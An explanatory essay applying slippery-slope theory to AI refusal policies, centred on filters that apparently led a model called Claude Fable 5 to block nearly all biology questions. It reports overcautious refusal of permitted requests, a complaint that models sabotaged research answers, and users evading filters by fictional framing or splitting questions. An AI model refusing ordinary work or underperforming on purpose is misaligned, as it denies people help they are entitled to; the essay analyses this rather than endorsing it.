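# When AI safety restrictions slide into overbroad refusal

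## What it means for a safety restriction to slide

AI companies restrict what their models will help people do in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and in practice these restrictions also block some harmless requests. A common warning is that a company will begin by refusing help with something plainly dangerous, and that its restrictions will grow until its models won't answer ordinary questions. This is a slippery slope argument. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, traces the type to a 1910 book by the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who called it the thin edge of the wedge. Logic textbooks usually list slippery slope arguments as fallacies, though they sometimes describe a particular one as good.

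Hardly anyone objects when a company forbids its AI models to help make biological weapons, but a later model might also block a student's question about how water gets through a cell membrane. In May 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced filters for "a narrow class" of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, and a user who asked the model about mitochondria got a pop-up instead of an answer. According to The News International's *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), the pop-up warned of measures that "flag messages on most cybersecurity or biology topics" and sent the user to another model, Opus 4.8. The order of these events is weak evidence that the later restriction grew out of the earlier one.

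### The parts of the argument

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find three parts in every slippery slope argument: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later "danger case" that clearly isn't, and a process by which making the first decision raises the likelihood of the second. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, add a fourth part, the speaker's conclusion that the first decision should be rejected because of where it may lead. In the student's case, the first decision is the rule against help with bioweapons, and the danger case is a model that will not teach basic biology. People tend to leave out the process that would lead from one to the other.

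The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a serialised version of a 2003 law review article, turns the parts into questions. How much do I like A? How much do I dislike B? How likely is A to lead others to support B? Put as a rough inequality, the argument succeeds when

[P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × harm of B > benefit of A.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company will block basic biology questions if it has a bioweapons rule, and a 35% chance that it will do so without one, because its models are becoming more capable. Only the difference of five percentage points counts against the rule. The 40% alone may be a good forecast of whether the company will block these questions, but it shows almost nothing about the rule.

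Five points can still be enough when B is terrible and A is worth little. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, asked 45 psychology students to rate 24 slope arguments. On average, the students rated the bad outcome 18% likely, or 25% likely if the first step went ahead, yet they took the arguments as strongly implying that the first step should not happen. Haigh, Wood and Stewart suggest that the inequality above explains this, because in most of these arguments the first step offered little compared with the harm of the bad outcome.

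A bioweapons rule is a different sort of first step because it may prevent enormous harm. A slope argument would justify dropping the rule altogether only if the expected harm from its spread were very large, and it's hard to see unanswered homework questions adding up to that much. The argument can more easily support writing the rule tightly or watching how the company applies it. But some listeners will probably mistake a person who supports the rule and worries about its spread for an opponent of it. In another of the experiments by Haigh and colleagues, 23 people read the same arguments and wrote down what they could infer about the speaker. For 77% of the arguments, they inferred that the speaker opposed the first step.

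Scholars disagree about what counts as a slippery slope. Volokh applies the term whenever A materially raises the probability that others will bring about B, whether gradually or suddenly. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objects that this definition covers every argument from bad consequences, and reserves the term for cases where A leads to B through a series of small analogous steps. For Corner and colleagues, a slippery slope requires people to come to accept what they now reject. More lung disease from legal cannabis would therefore be an ordinary bad consequence, but legalization would be a slippery slope if it softened attitudes until cocaine became legal too.

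The broad definition seems more useful for AI refusals. A company can go from blocking weapons questions to blocking nearly all of biology in a single product launch, with no small steps in between, and if the earlier rule helped cause the later one, that is worth knowing whatever we call it. But the broad definition doesn't separate different kinds of cases, so we have to distinguish them by how the earlier rule led to the later one.

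Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish a slippery slope argument, which is a prediction, from a slippery slope event, which is what the argument predicts. A persuasive argument can prevent the event. If a company heeds the warning and keeps its rule narrow, that outcome does not prove the warning was unfounded.

### Where a refusal comes from

An AI service can reject a request at several layers, and a change at one layer may not show up at the others.

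Safety restrictions first enter a model in training, when developers teach it to decline certain requests. Developers can also leave the model less skilled at certain tasks, in which case its answers are worse than they might have been and the user gets no notice. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports a recent dispute in which a software developer complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers "at serving time", but had limited some AI research skills of the newer Fable 5.2 in training.

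Restrictions can also come from classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and can block them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5 came out, flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, they went to the less capable Opus 4.8, an arrangement known as a fallback. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. The same flag could therefore result in a weaker answer for one user and a refusal for another. Rewording a request mid-conversation may change a trained model's reply, but it can't undo a block that has already happened, so *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) logs classifier blocks separately from model refusals.

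The usage policy is the written statement of what customers may do with the service. It gives the company grounds to act against an account, but it doesn't block anything by itself. It is also one place where outsiders can look up what the company says it forbids.

The people who write and enforce such rules usually work in trust and safety, a field that developed to police content and conduct on online platforms. For an AI model, much of the job is turning a rule into something a machine can apply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced a narrower biology filter, describes how staff rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, asked internal and external experts for comments, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught the dangerous material. The scope of the restriction can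 shift at any of these stages, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Four kinds of sliding

People say that a restriction "slid" when they mean quite different events.

Sometimes the written rule widens. Rizzo and Whitman cite an American court that struck down a town's ban on a Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois. The judges feared that allowing an exception to free speech for "psychic trauma" would later force them to allow exceptions for anger, unrest and mere dispute. The AI counterpart would be a policy that forbids help with making pathogens in one version and help with virology in the next. This kind of slide is the easiest to check because anyone with both versions can compare them.

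Enforcement can also become broader than a rule whose wording hasn't changed. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its weapons filters did not aim to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, "although they may incidentally prevent this". According to the company's help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, filters against weapons-related tasks may also "inadvertently flag normal content". In June 2026 a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported, according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, that Fable 5's classifier fired on inputs like "Hello", though no written rule calls for this. Such errors count as a slide only if the gap between rule and practice has grown over time.

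A subtler change happens in how people judge cases. Corner and colleagues point out that everyday categories have no sharp edges, and that each borderline case someone admits to a category extends its boundary for the next one. In their example, if you learn that a 10 kg dog counts as underweight, you will readily say the same of a 10.5 kg dog. You would be much less inclined to if you knew only that 5 kg is underweight and 15 kg is overweight. Similarly, once a reviewer has marked one doubtful question about toxins as harmful, a slightly milder question is easier to mark as harmful too, because it closely resembles the first. The wording of the rule hasn't changed, and the reviewer may sincerely report applying it as before.

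Finally, a trained model can generalise beyond its examples. Röttger, in *Tackling Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, contrasts a request for "a gram of coke" with one for "a can of coke". A model that has seen a word mostly in harmful requests may respond to the word alone and refuse both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking "How to kill a python process", and describes how training that makes a model refuse more of the toxic prompts can also make it refuse more of the harmless ones that resemble them. Words that aren't violent can also trigger refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models in criminal-law settings, found that invoking legal authority could raise the refusal rate.

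This last kind fits the classical theory badly. Rizzo and Whitman consider only slopes that run through people's arguments and justifications, and exclude purely causal chains. When a model overgeneralises from its training, no argument is involved. The result is more like a drug's side effect than a loss of political nerve, so a campaign to hold the line would do little for the Python programmer. The remedy is technical: better examples and more testing.

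It is not always clear whether a refusal was an enforcement error or what the rule required. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a program that analyses RNA sequencing data, from C++ into Rust. The service flagged the request immediately. Anthropic later listed translating code into more secure languages among the benign uses that its cybersecurity classifiers should let through, so the block may have been an enforcement error. But salmon handles genetic data, and if the biology filter flagged the request, the block may have been what the company's rule at the time required.

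### Too broad on the first day

All four kinds of sliding require an earlier time when the restriction did not block too much, so a restriction that was too broad from its first day has not slid. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer treats the complaint against such a restriction as a separate argument, which he calls the argument from excess breadth. Mayo retells Schauer's example in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*. Suppose a government bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb on the ground that publication could endanger the public. That reason is too broad even if the government never extends the ban, because it already covers a pamphlet against seatbelts.

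Supporters of a restriction can also fix an overly broad justification more directly, by asking for the same result on narrower grounds, as Volokh notes in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Mayo doubts that the line between an overly broad justification and a slippery slope is always sharp. Courts have to state their reasons, but other people often act without being clear about theirs, so it is uncertain how much they have committed themselves to. AI companies fall somewhere in between, since they publish some of their reasons.

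A false positive is a harmless request that a system treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Anthropic illustrates both with a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, which could block legitimate engineering coursework if it is too cautious or help a bad actor if it is not cautious enough. In a preliminary test on hundreds of synthetic queries, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and produced no false positives. Because the test was small and used no real queries, it is weak evidence about how the classifier would treat real students.

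The remaining two terms describe different sources of false positives. Over-refusal means that a model or its filter declines, blocks or downgrades a request that the company's rules allow. An overbroad rule blocks many harmless requests even when the system applies it perfectly. The user sees the same notice in both cases, but if the rule is overbroad, retraining the filter to follow it more accurately would not help.

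The student's unanswered question looks much more like the result of an overbroad rule. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", because the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon and a finer filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It deliberately included a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Fable 5's biology block was therefore already broad at launch. The filters did widen between May 2025 and June 2026, and Anthropic attributes the later block to a more capable model. That is the company's own account, and it doesn't settle whether having filters already in place made a broad block easier to choose.

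There are three views of such cases, and each could be right about some restrictions. The sceptical view is that slippery slope arguments usually fail, because the people who make them seldom supply what Schauer, quoted in The Incidental Economist, calls "the necessary empirical support". Volokh's mechanism view is that some slopes are real, and that we can find them by identifying the concrete process through which one decision makes a later one more likely. The overbreadth view is that refusals are often too broad from the start, because developers choose a wide safety margin or cannot yet train a narrow one, so there may be no slide to explain.

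## Why many slippery slope arguments fail

Many slippery slope arguments are bad, but for different reasons. LaFollette recalls a preacher who in 1846 opposed freeing enslaved Americans because Black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. The forecast was fairly accurate, but the preacher was wrong to think the outcome bad. Other slippery slope arguments get the forecast wrong, and some contain a logical error, so it isn't enough to answer a warning with "that's a slippery slope argument". Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, found that textbooks disagreed about what the supposed fallacy was, and argued that two of the four types of argument given that name need not involve a logical error.

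### No reason to expect the next step

Glen Whitman wrote on the blog Agoraphilia in 2004 that when slippery slope arguments are fallacious, it is usually because the speaker hasn't specified the process leading from the first decision to the danger case. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, people try to explain slippery slopes to an alien by saying that they would like to ban Holocaust denial but won't, because the ban would be a step towards banning unpopular political views. The alien suggests that they ban Holocaust denial and leave the unpopular views alone. The suggestion is fair, and many people who warn of slippery slopes have no answer to it.

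LaFollette imagines devoted parents who leave their children with a sitter and go out to dinner. A critic warns that one selfish evening will lead to others, until the parents mortgage the college fund for a cruise around the world. Nobody takes this seriously, because nothing we know about such parents makes the cruise likely. By contrast, suppose an alcoholic who has been sober for two years asks a counsellor about having one drink at an office party. The counsellor says no, and the advice is good because the counsellor knows how the client's earlier attempts at a single drink ended.

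LaFollette argues that without evidence like the counsellor's, there is no reason to believe in the slide, and that a speaker who has such evidence can present it directly and drop the talk of slopes. The first point seems right, but the second is mostly about labels. The counsellor's evidence supports the claim that one drink leads to more, so on the broad definition the advice is a good slippery slope argument.

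Schauer also treats the slide as a prediction that needs support. The Incidental Economist quotes the law professor Andrew Koppelman on the mistake of treating it as a matter of logic. In theory, the US government could use its taxing power to take 100% of everyone's income, but nobody has an incentive to do that, so the power doesn't put the country on a slope towards it. Its post *The slippery slope* applies the same reasoning to the American dispute over compulsory health insurance, in which opponents warned that Congress could next make people buy broccoli. It quotes Andrew Sabl's point that Congress had held that power for a very long time and had never used it.

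Listeners often fail to notice a missing mechanism when they already dislike the first step. LaFollette thinks this is why opponents of euthanasia find slope arguments against it so convincing. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* describes how someone who thinks an act is wrong may come to believe, for that reason, that it will end in disaster, and then cite the disaster as the reason it's wrong. A person who thinks adults should get any information they ask for will probably find it easy to believe that a bioweapons rule will spread. Jefferson's survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* therefore recommends finding out whether the speaker objects to the first step itself, since that would be the objection to discuss.

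### Chains of merely possible steps

Even when a speaker does supply the steps, each can be plausible and the whole chain doubtful. Suppose a company blocks questions about making pathogens. Say there is an 80% chance that it will go on to block questions about growing viruses, an 80% chance that it will then block laboratory biology in general, and an 80% chance that it will then block school biology. The chance of going all the way is

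0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. With five such steps it would be 33%. Listeners who hear that each step is likely may take the end to be likely too, and speakers seldom correct them. LaFollette observes that people who give these arguments rarely conclude that the first step is *probably* wrong, although their premises support nothing stronger.

Slippery slope arguments often leave out the intermediate steps, so no one can estimate how likely those steps are. When Britain decided in 2015 to allow babies with genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease, opponents called it the first step on the road to designer babies. Walton judges that this argument fails as it stands because its supporters gave only the first step and the final outcome.

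The multiplication can also make the slide seem less likely than it is. Each 80% has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying separate estimates works only if the steps are independent, and they usually aren't. If the company took the first step because its managers fear bad publicity, that fear will make the later steps more likely. If those are 95% likely each, the total rises to 72%. But if customers complain after each new block, the later steps might fall to 60% and 40%, which would bring the total down to 19%.

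A single chain of steps is also only one way a slide can happen. Volokh stresses, in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that decision A can make decision B more likely in many ways. Suppose a bioweapons rule could lead to blocked school biology because reviewers stretch it, because executives reuse its filter for something else, or because the model overgeneralises from its training. If each route has a 20% chance of leading there, and none affects the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A critic who shows that reviewers won't stretch the rule reduces that only to 36%. Multiplying the probabilities along one chain is a good reply to someone who calls a slide inevitable, but it isn't enough to show that a slide is unlikely.

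### Vague boundaries and arbitrary lines

Some slope arguments contain no forecast at all. The speaker reasons that because nobody can say exactly where the acceptable cases end, there is no real difference between acceptable and unacceptable ones. This is the reasoning of the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, which Walton traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of about Plato's time. Take one grain from a heap of sand and a heap remains. Keep going and, by the same reasoning, a single grain is a heap. For refusals, the argument would run like this:

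- A model should refuse question 1, which asks how to grow anthrax for an attack.
- If a model should refuse any question in the series, it should also refuse the next one, which is only slightly milder.
- So a model should refuse question 1,000, which asks how yeast makes bread rise.

Jefferson reports wide agreement that arguments of this kind fail. Philosophers still dispute the best solution to the paradox, but they don't conclude that a bald man and a man with a full head of hair are the same. The reasoning also works as well backwards. If we begin with yeast, which the model should obviously discuss, it seems to follow that the model should help with the anthrax. At most, the vagueness shows that some decisions in the middle will be a bit arbitrary.

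The philosopher Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes two complaints that are easily confused. In a "horrible result" argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. In Williams's example, rules limit how long scientists may experiment on spare IVF embryos, and opponents predict a natural progression to ever longer periods, until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. In an "arbitrary result" argument, the objection is to the slope itself, because wherever we stop, we could just as well have stopped a little earlier or later.

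The complaint about arbitrariness is usually weak, because people can have a good reason to draw a line without having a good reason to put it in one exact place. Jefferson gives the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but a town needs a limit, and drivers need to know what it is. Once a limit of 30 is posted, that is a reason to keep it. Similarly, a classifier that scores requests for danger has to block those above some score. A slightly different score might have worked as well, but that isn't a reason to block everything.

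An arbitrary line helps less against the horrible result argument, where the worry is that people won't keep to it. Williams writes that the central question here is what we mean by a "natural progression". Jefferson reports that the philosopher Govert den Hartogh finds such predictions odd. He asks why, if we can see today that A is acceptable and B isn't, we should expect to lose that ability. A story Williams borrows from Nelson Goodman offers an answer. Experts accepted Han van Meegeren's increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a set of "Vermeers" that already included the earlier forgeries. It became obvious how bad the latest were only when the experts set all the forgeries aside. They had lowered their standards without ever having a good reason to. So people can slide from A to B even if a sorites is worthless as proof that the two are alike,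 and experiments can test how readily they do.

### What would have happened anyway

A slippery slope argument can correctly predict B but wrongly identify A as its cause. In the debate over physician-assisted suicide, the bioethicist John Arras warned about choices that weren't voluntary enough, doctors who treat pain badly, and worse effects on poor patients. LaFollette takes these worries seriously but points out that American medicine already had problems of this kind. These problems are good reasons to reform medicine and to be careful about legalization, but they aren't evidence that legalization would cause them.

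The Incidental Economist argues that many slippery slope arguments fail because A and B often share a cause. If the same motives lead a legislature to require health insurance and later to require broccoli, either law could have come first, so the blog concludes that there was never a slope. But a shared cause doesn't rule out a slope. Fear of terrorism might lead a country to introduce voluntary identity cards and then compulsory ones, and the voluntary scheme might still have made the compulsory one cheaper to set up. To find out, we would have to compare that country with a similar one that had the same fears but never introduced voluntary cards.

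Refusing A has consequences as well. LaFollette's parents, if they never go out to dinner, may form a habit of neglecting each other. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may end up depending on fossil fuels. The Volokh Conspiracy lists among the critics' objections the question of what to do when the slope seems slippery both ways. An AI company with no bioweapons rule might, after a scare, rush out a much cruder filter than it would have written calmly. If that is likely enough, P(B given A) − P(B without A) is negative, and the danger of over-refusal becomes a reason to adopt the rule.

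It may also be wrong to assume that B, the predicted outcome, is bad. Jefferson discusses the philosopher Thomas Douglas's argument that if future generations will find B acceptable, this is some evidence that it is acceptable. The argument gives less support to overbroad refusal, since a student who stops asking biology questions because the model never answers them hasn't come to approve of the policy. Jefferson makes the related point that many slippery slope warnings are about people with different values getting their way.

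### A slope argument against slope arguments

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, the philosopher David Enoch (2001) argues that using slippery slope arguments is itself a slippery slope. Such arguments rely on our imperfect ability to draw distinctions and stick to them. If we could reliably keep an acceptable A apart from an unacceptable B, we could safely allow A. But to use slippery slope arguments well, we have to distinguish the distinctions we keep well from those we keep badly, and we should expect to be imperfect at that too. He concludes that people who start out with good slippery slope arguments will end up using bad ones, so they would do better not to start.

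The argument is clever but probably less damaging than it looks. People may be imperfect at drawing distinctions in general and still have some ability to tell likely slides from unlikely ones. Jefferson reports that Corner and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people can do this. Jefferson is more cautious, because judgments of similarity vary so much. For example, someone who sees gay marriage as deeply unnatural may sincerely think it a short step to marrying animals.

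Following Enoch's advice may also start a slippery slope in the opposite direction. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* quotes Schauer, who wrote that because so many slippery slope claims are exaggerated, well-informed people can "sneer" at all of them. People who get used to sneering may well dismiss a warning that deserves consideration.

### Judging one argument at a time

Some writers point to badly founded slippery slope arguments and want people to avoid the form altogether. In *Slipping on Slippery Slope Arguments*, Fumagalli (2018) answers that these instances don't justify giving up the rest, since several real mechanisms do produce slippery slopes. LaFollette anticipated the objection that people also put false premises into arguments of the form "if p then q; p; so q", yet nobody proposes to abandon those. LaFollette's answer is that slope arguments are especially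 prone to vagueness, sway people more easily, and always have a better substitute. Vagueness and easy persuasion are good reasons to be careful, but they don't show whether a particular warning is true. People regularly judge warnings individually, and Mayo notes that most of us take warnings about where cocaine leads seriously but find similar warnings about card playing hysterical.

Stevens (2023), in *Precedent Slippery Slopes*, notes that several authors have found slippery slope arguments valid, even strong, where judges have to follow precedent. Walton's example is the 1989 Supreme Court case of a protester who burned an American flag. If the government could forbid that, Justice Brennan asked, could it also forbid burning state flags, or copies of the Constitution? Judges are supposed to treat like cases alike, so one ruling puts pressure on the next, but an AI company's earlier refusals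 don't bind it in this way.

Walton's own model of a reasonable slope argument is a father's warning to his daughter about heroin. She could stop at first. Pleasure would draw her on, withdrawal would later make stopping much harder, and she couldn't know in advance when she would lose control. Walton calls such pressures "drivers" and the uncertain stretch where control slips away the "gray zone". Put as questions to the person giving the warning, Walton's requirements come to roughly this:

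- What are the steps between the first decision and the bad outcome?
- What pushes people from each step to the next?
- Where, roughly, does it become hard to stop, and why?
- Is the outcome bad enough to justify giving up the first step?
- Could someone draw a bright line in the gray zone and halt the slide there?

For Walton, one of the most important questions to ask about a slippery slope argument is whether a bright line could stop the slide. Walton argues that a critic can raise this question before knowing where the line would go, because courts often work out such lines case by case. That seems generous to the critic, since a line that nobody has drawn or promised to keep does little to stop a slide.

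The requirement that a slippery slope involve loss of control fits AI refusals poorly. Unlike an addict, who may be unable to stop, a company can retrain a classifier, and Anthropic later narrowed its biology filter. If a slippery slope had to include a point of no return, hardly any warning about refusals would qualify. It's more useful to ask how difficult it would be for the company to reverse a restriction.

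Some defenders of slippery slope arguments ask for less certainty when the outcome would be terrible. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow, 2023) interprets the worry that geoengineering research will slide into harmful deployment in this way. *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends a "precautionary slippery slope argument". Defenders of these arguments still need to answer LaFollette's point that any action could conceivably end in disaster. By that reasoning, someone could oppose educating the poor because it might cause a nuclear meltdown. Precaution is also little use to someone worried about over-refusal, because the bioweapons rule is itself a precaution against a catastrophe.

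### A prediction that came true for the wrong reason

Suppose that when Anthropic announced its weapons filters in May 2025, someone had argued that a company that refuses questions about pathogens will end up refusing ordinary biology questions, because no sharp line separates the two. Thirteen months later Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology queries, and the prediction would have looked very good.

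The argument still fails the sorites test because it relies only on the boundary being vague, and vagueness gives a company no reason to put its line at one end of the range. Anthropic later narrowed the filter even though the difference between dangerous and ordinary biology was as blurred as before.

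## How one restriction can make a wider one more likely

A forecaster in May 2025 could have made a better forecast by naming something that the first weapons filters could change, such as the cost of building the next filter, and explaining why that change would make a broad block on biology more likely. Volokh (2003) catalogues such processes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, with examples mostly from American disputes about guns, speech and privacy.

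In Volokh's definition, A makes it more likely that *others* will bring about B. We may still distinguish A from B, but other people may be making the decision by then. Volokh is less concerned with whether anyone could draw a line between the two than with whether later voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw it there. The people who wrote a narrow rule at an AI company may have little say over how reviewers, executives and regulators later treat it.

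Suppose a company is thinking of refusing to explain how to pick locks (A). The rule would prevent $1 million of burglaries a year. The danger is that the company will later refuse all questions about locks, alarms and home security (B), which would cost its users $8 million a year. If the chance of B is 30% with the rule and 10% without it, the slope costs

(0.30 − 0.10) × $8 million = $1.6 million,

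which is more than the rule is worth. If the chance without the rule is 20%, the slope costs only $0.8 million and the company should adopt the rule. The answer depends on a number that nobody can observe, the chance of B in a world where the company never took the first step. Identifying a mechanism is a way of estimating it.

Volokh grants that slippery slopes would be rare if people were fully informed, had settled opinions, and always preferred a compromise to the extreme they disliked. If a wider step B was unpopular before the first step A, it would stay unpopular afterwards. Many slippery-slope mechanisms work because real people don't meet these conditions.

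### Voters who like the middle option least

Imagine that an AI company's staff vote on how its model should treat questions about poisons. It could answer them all (0), refuse when the user seems to intend harm (A), or refuse them all (B). The staff fall into three groups:

| Share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No rule (0) | Strict rule (B) | Mild rule (A) |
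| 30% | Mild rule (A) | No rule (0) | Strict rule (B) |
| 40% | Strict rule (B) | Mild rule (A) | No rule (0) |

The first group would prefer to have no rule, but it most dislikes a model that guesses at people's intentions. Volokh calls this kind of ranking a multi-peaked preference, because a graph of how much the group likes each option peaks at both ends.

If someone proposes the strict rule at the outset, the first two groups vote against it and it loses 60 to 40. If someone proposes the mild rule instead, the second and third groups support it and it wins 70 to 30. If someone proposes the strict rule once the mild rule is in force, the first group votes for it because it prefers the strict rule to the mild one, and the strict rule wins 70 to 30.

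Nobody has changed their mind, and everybody can tell A from B. The second group ended up with the option it liked least because it voted for its favourite. If it had foreseen this, it could have voted with the first group and kept the model free of rules by 60 to 40, but the company would then have gone without a mild rule that 70% preferred to none.

After the strict rule passes, 60% of the staff still prefer no rule, so another vote would repeal it, and the mild rule could then win again. Rizzo and Whitman, who give a similar example, identify this as Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes can cycle through the same options. They add that policies are often so hard to reverse that the cycle stops. Volokh stops it in his own examples by requiring 55% for any change, but the 60% repeal would still pass here. A two-thirds requirement would block the repeal and still let both 70% votes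 pass.

AI companies rarely decide on restrictions by a staff vote, but they may need several teams to agree. If this kind of slippery slope existed, we would expect both people who want no rule and people who want a stricter one to complain about the mild rule. We would also expect restrictions to be hard to remove, either because reversing them takes a lot of work or because any change needs broad agreement. If a simple majority could easily repeal the strict rule in this example, it wouldn't last.

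### The first rule makes the second cheaper

Several of Volokh's mechanisms produce these unstable compromises. In the simplest, the first restriction removes practical and legal obstacles to the next. To confiscate guns without knowing who owns them, a government would have to search every home, which would be expensive, unpopular and, in the United States, unconstitutional. Once owners have registered their guns, the police know where to go, and a judge may accept the registration as grounds for a search warrant. Confiscation is then easier even if nobody has come to view it more favorably.

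In Volokh's second example, a city is considering cameras on street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because of the expense. If the full system comes up first, it fails with 42% of the vote, whereas the modest system would pass with 56%. A few years after the modest system passes, the full system gets 60%, because the city has already paid for the cameras and expense is no longer an objection.

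A draft of *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2002) mentions Social Security numbers. When the US government introduced them, it gave assurances that they wouldn't serve as national identity numbers, but once it had paid for the system, it was tempting to use them for much else.

At an AI company, the equivalent of the cameras would be classifiers, training data and review staff. If falling costs were driving the spread of restrictions, new restrictions would tend to reuse these resources and appear soon after they were ready. Restrictions would also come first in subjects where reuse was easy, even if other subjects were just as dangerous. Experience can lower costs too, so a company might say that its success with one filter gave it the confidence to launch another. A company that pays for a whole separate system for each new subject is probably widening its restrictions for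 some other reason.

### Rules that people evade

Some people would prefer marijuana to be legal, but once the law forbids it, they would rather see the ban enforced harshly than ignored. Volokh calls the result an enforcement need slope. In his example, a strictly enforced ban proposed at the outset gets 50% of the vote and fails, while a laxly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Once the lax ban is law, strict enforcement also gets 60%.

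Volokh admits he missed a slope of this kind. He had written an article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. The authorities would send the ticket to the car's owner, who could escape it by showing that someone else was driving. Readers pointed out that drivers might wear floppy hats and large sunglasses to hide their faces, and that there would then be pressure to fine the owner whoever was driving. Volokh didn't object to fining owners, but thought the article could have warned readers who would object.

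Volokh also suggests that evasion may harden people's attitudes because a ban drives away the most law-abiding dealers and users, which makes the typical offender less sympathetic. Something similar could happen with a subject that a model won't discuss. If ordinary users stop asking, a larger share of the remaining questions will come from people trying to get around the block, and reviewers may conclude that almost everyone who asks has bad intentions.

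When evasion leads to wider restrictions, a rule expands soon after reports that users have evaded it, and the new version covers their workarounds, such as fictional framing or splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. The company would cite evasion as its reason, even if it had found no new danger. If the company learned that users were getting past a filter and didn't change it, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

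### Demands for equal treatment

Voters who want the state to fund only public schools may still think it unfair to offer vouchers for secular private schools but not religious ones. A secular voucher scheme can therefore pass and then expand to all schools, even if the wider scheme would have failed at the start. The reason is again that some voters like the compromise least, this time because it treats people unequally.

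Volokh thinks equality arguments seem to have widened access to assisted suicide in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They later extended this to patients who weren't dying but whose suffering was unbearable, then to mental suffering, and in 1994 to a fifty-year-old woman whose suffering came partly from the death of her two sons. Her doctor argued that intolerable psychological suffering was no different from intolerable physical suffering.

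Volokh uses the phrase "censorship envy" to describe how, when one group gets an exception to free speech that suits it, other groups may feel more aggrieved that they lack one. For example, some supporters of campus speech codes argued that the law already restricts speech to protect copyright holders and people's reputations, so it should also protect Black students from racist abuse.

If a refusal policy were spreading in this way, people would cite an existing restriction when demanding a new one. If a model won't write jokes about one religion, members of another will ask why it writes jokes about theirs. The restriction would then extend to comparable groups or subjects more than to milder requests about the original one, and the company would probably give consistency as its reason. Such demands don't always lead to a wider restriction, because a company can also treat everyone equally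 by dropping the existing one. Volokh notes that if a legislature bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes, a court will probably strike down the whole ban.

### Rules that are too much work

A compromise can also collapse because it is hard to administer. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. Abolishing the exception would have reduced restrictions, but the collapse of another compromise allowed more of them. Courts had let legislatures set prices only in businesses "affected with a public interest". Volokh suggests that a limit like this can require so many disputable decisions that judges eventually abandon it and leave legislatures free to set prices.

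The mild rule about poisons has the same weakness, because someone, or some classifier, has to judge what each user intends. If the burden of administering a fine distinction were causing a slide, we would expect the company to try it, find that reviewers disagreed or made too many mistakes, and replace it with a cruder rule. We would also expect the company to cite workload, speed or inconsistency as its reason. This counts as a slide only if the company tried the finer rule first. A company that chooses the cruder rule at launch, because it expects the finer one to take too long, started with a rule that was too broad.

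### Rules that change people's minds

A rule can also change people's views, though none of these mechanisms requires that. Volokh imagines asking someone whether peyote, a drug made from a cactus, is dangerous. The person isn't an expert but knows that peyote is illegal and assumes that Congress consulted experts. Volokh calls this reasoning the is-ought heuristic. It is often a sensible way to save time, but it means adopting A can persuade people of the principle behind A, which they may then apply to B.

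People may also remember a broader principle than the one that justified the first decision. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled, partly because callers know the phone company keeps such records, since long-distance calls appear on their bills. In 2001, when Congress debated a similar power to track email and web browsing, people argued at length about the analogy with telephone numbers. But they no longer discussed the point about phone bills, which didn't apply to the internet.

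Several rules can together make a wider restriction more likely, even if each has careful limits. For example, copyright doesn't protect facts, and the right to control commercial use of one's name doesn't apply to news. These limits are specific to each rule, but both rules rest on the idea that the law may give people control over what others say. Each new rule of this kind reinforces that idea without reinforcing the limits of the others. Similarly, if a company has separate rules on biology, chemistry and hacking, its staff might remember that models should withhold risky information but forget the exceptions.

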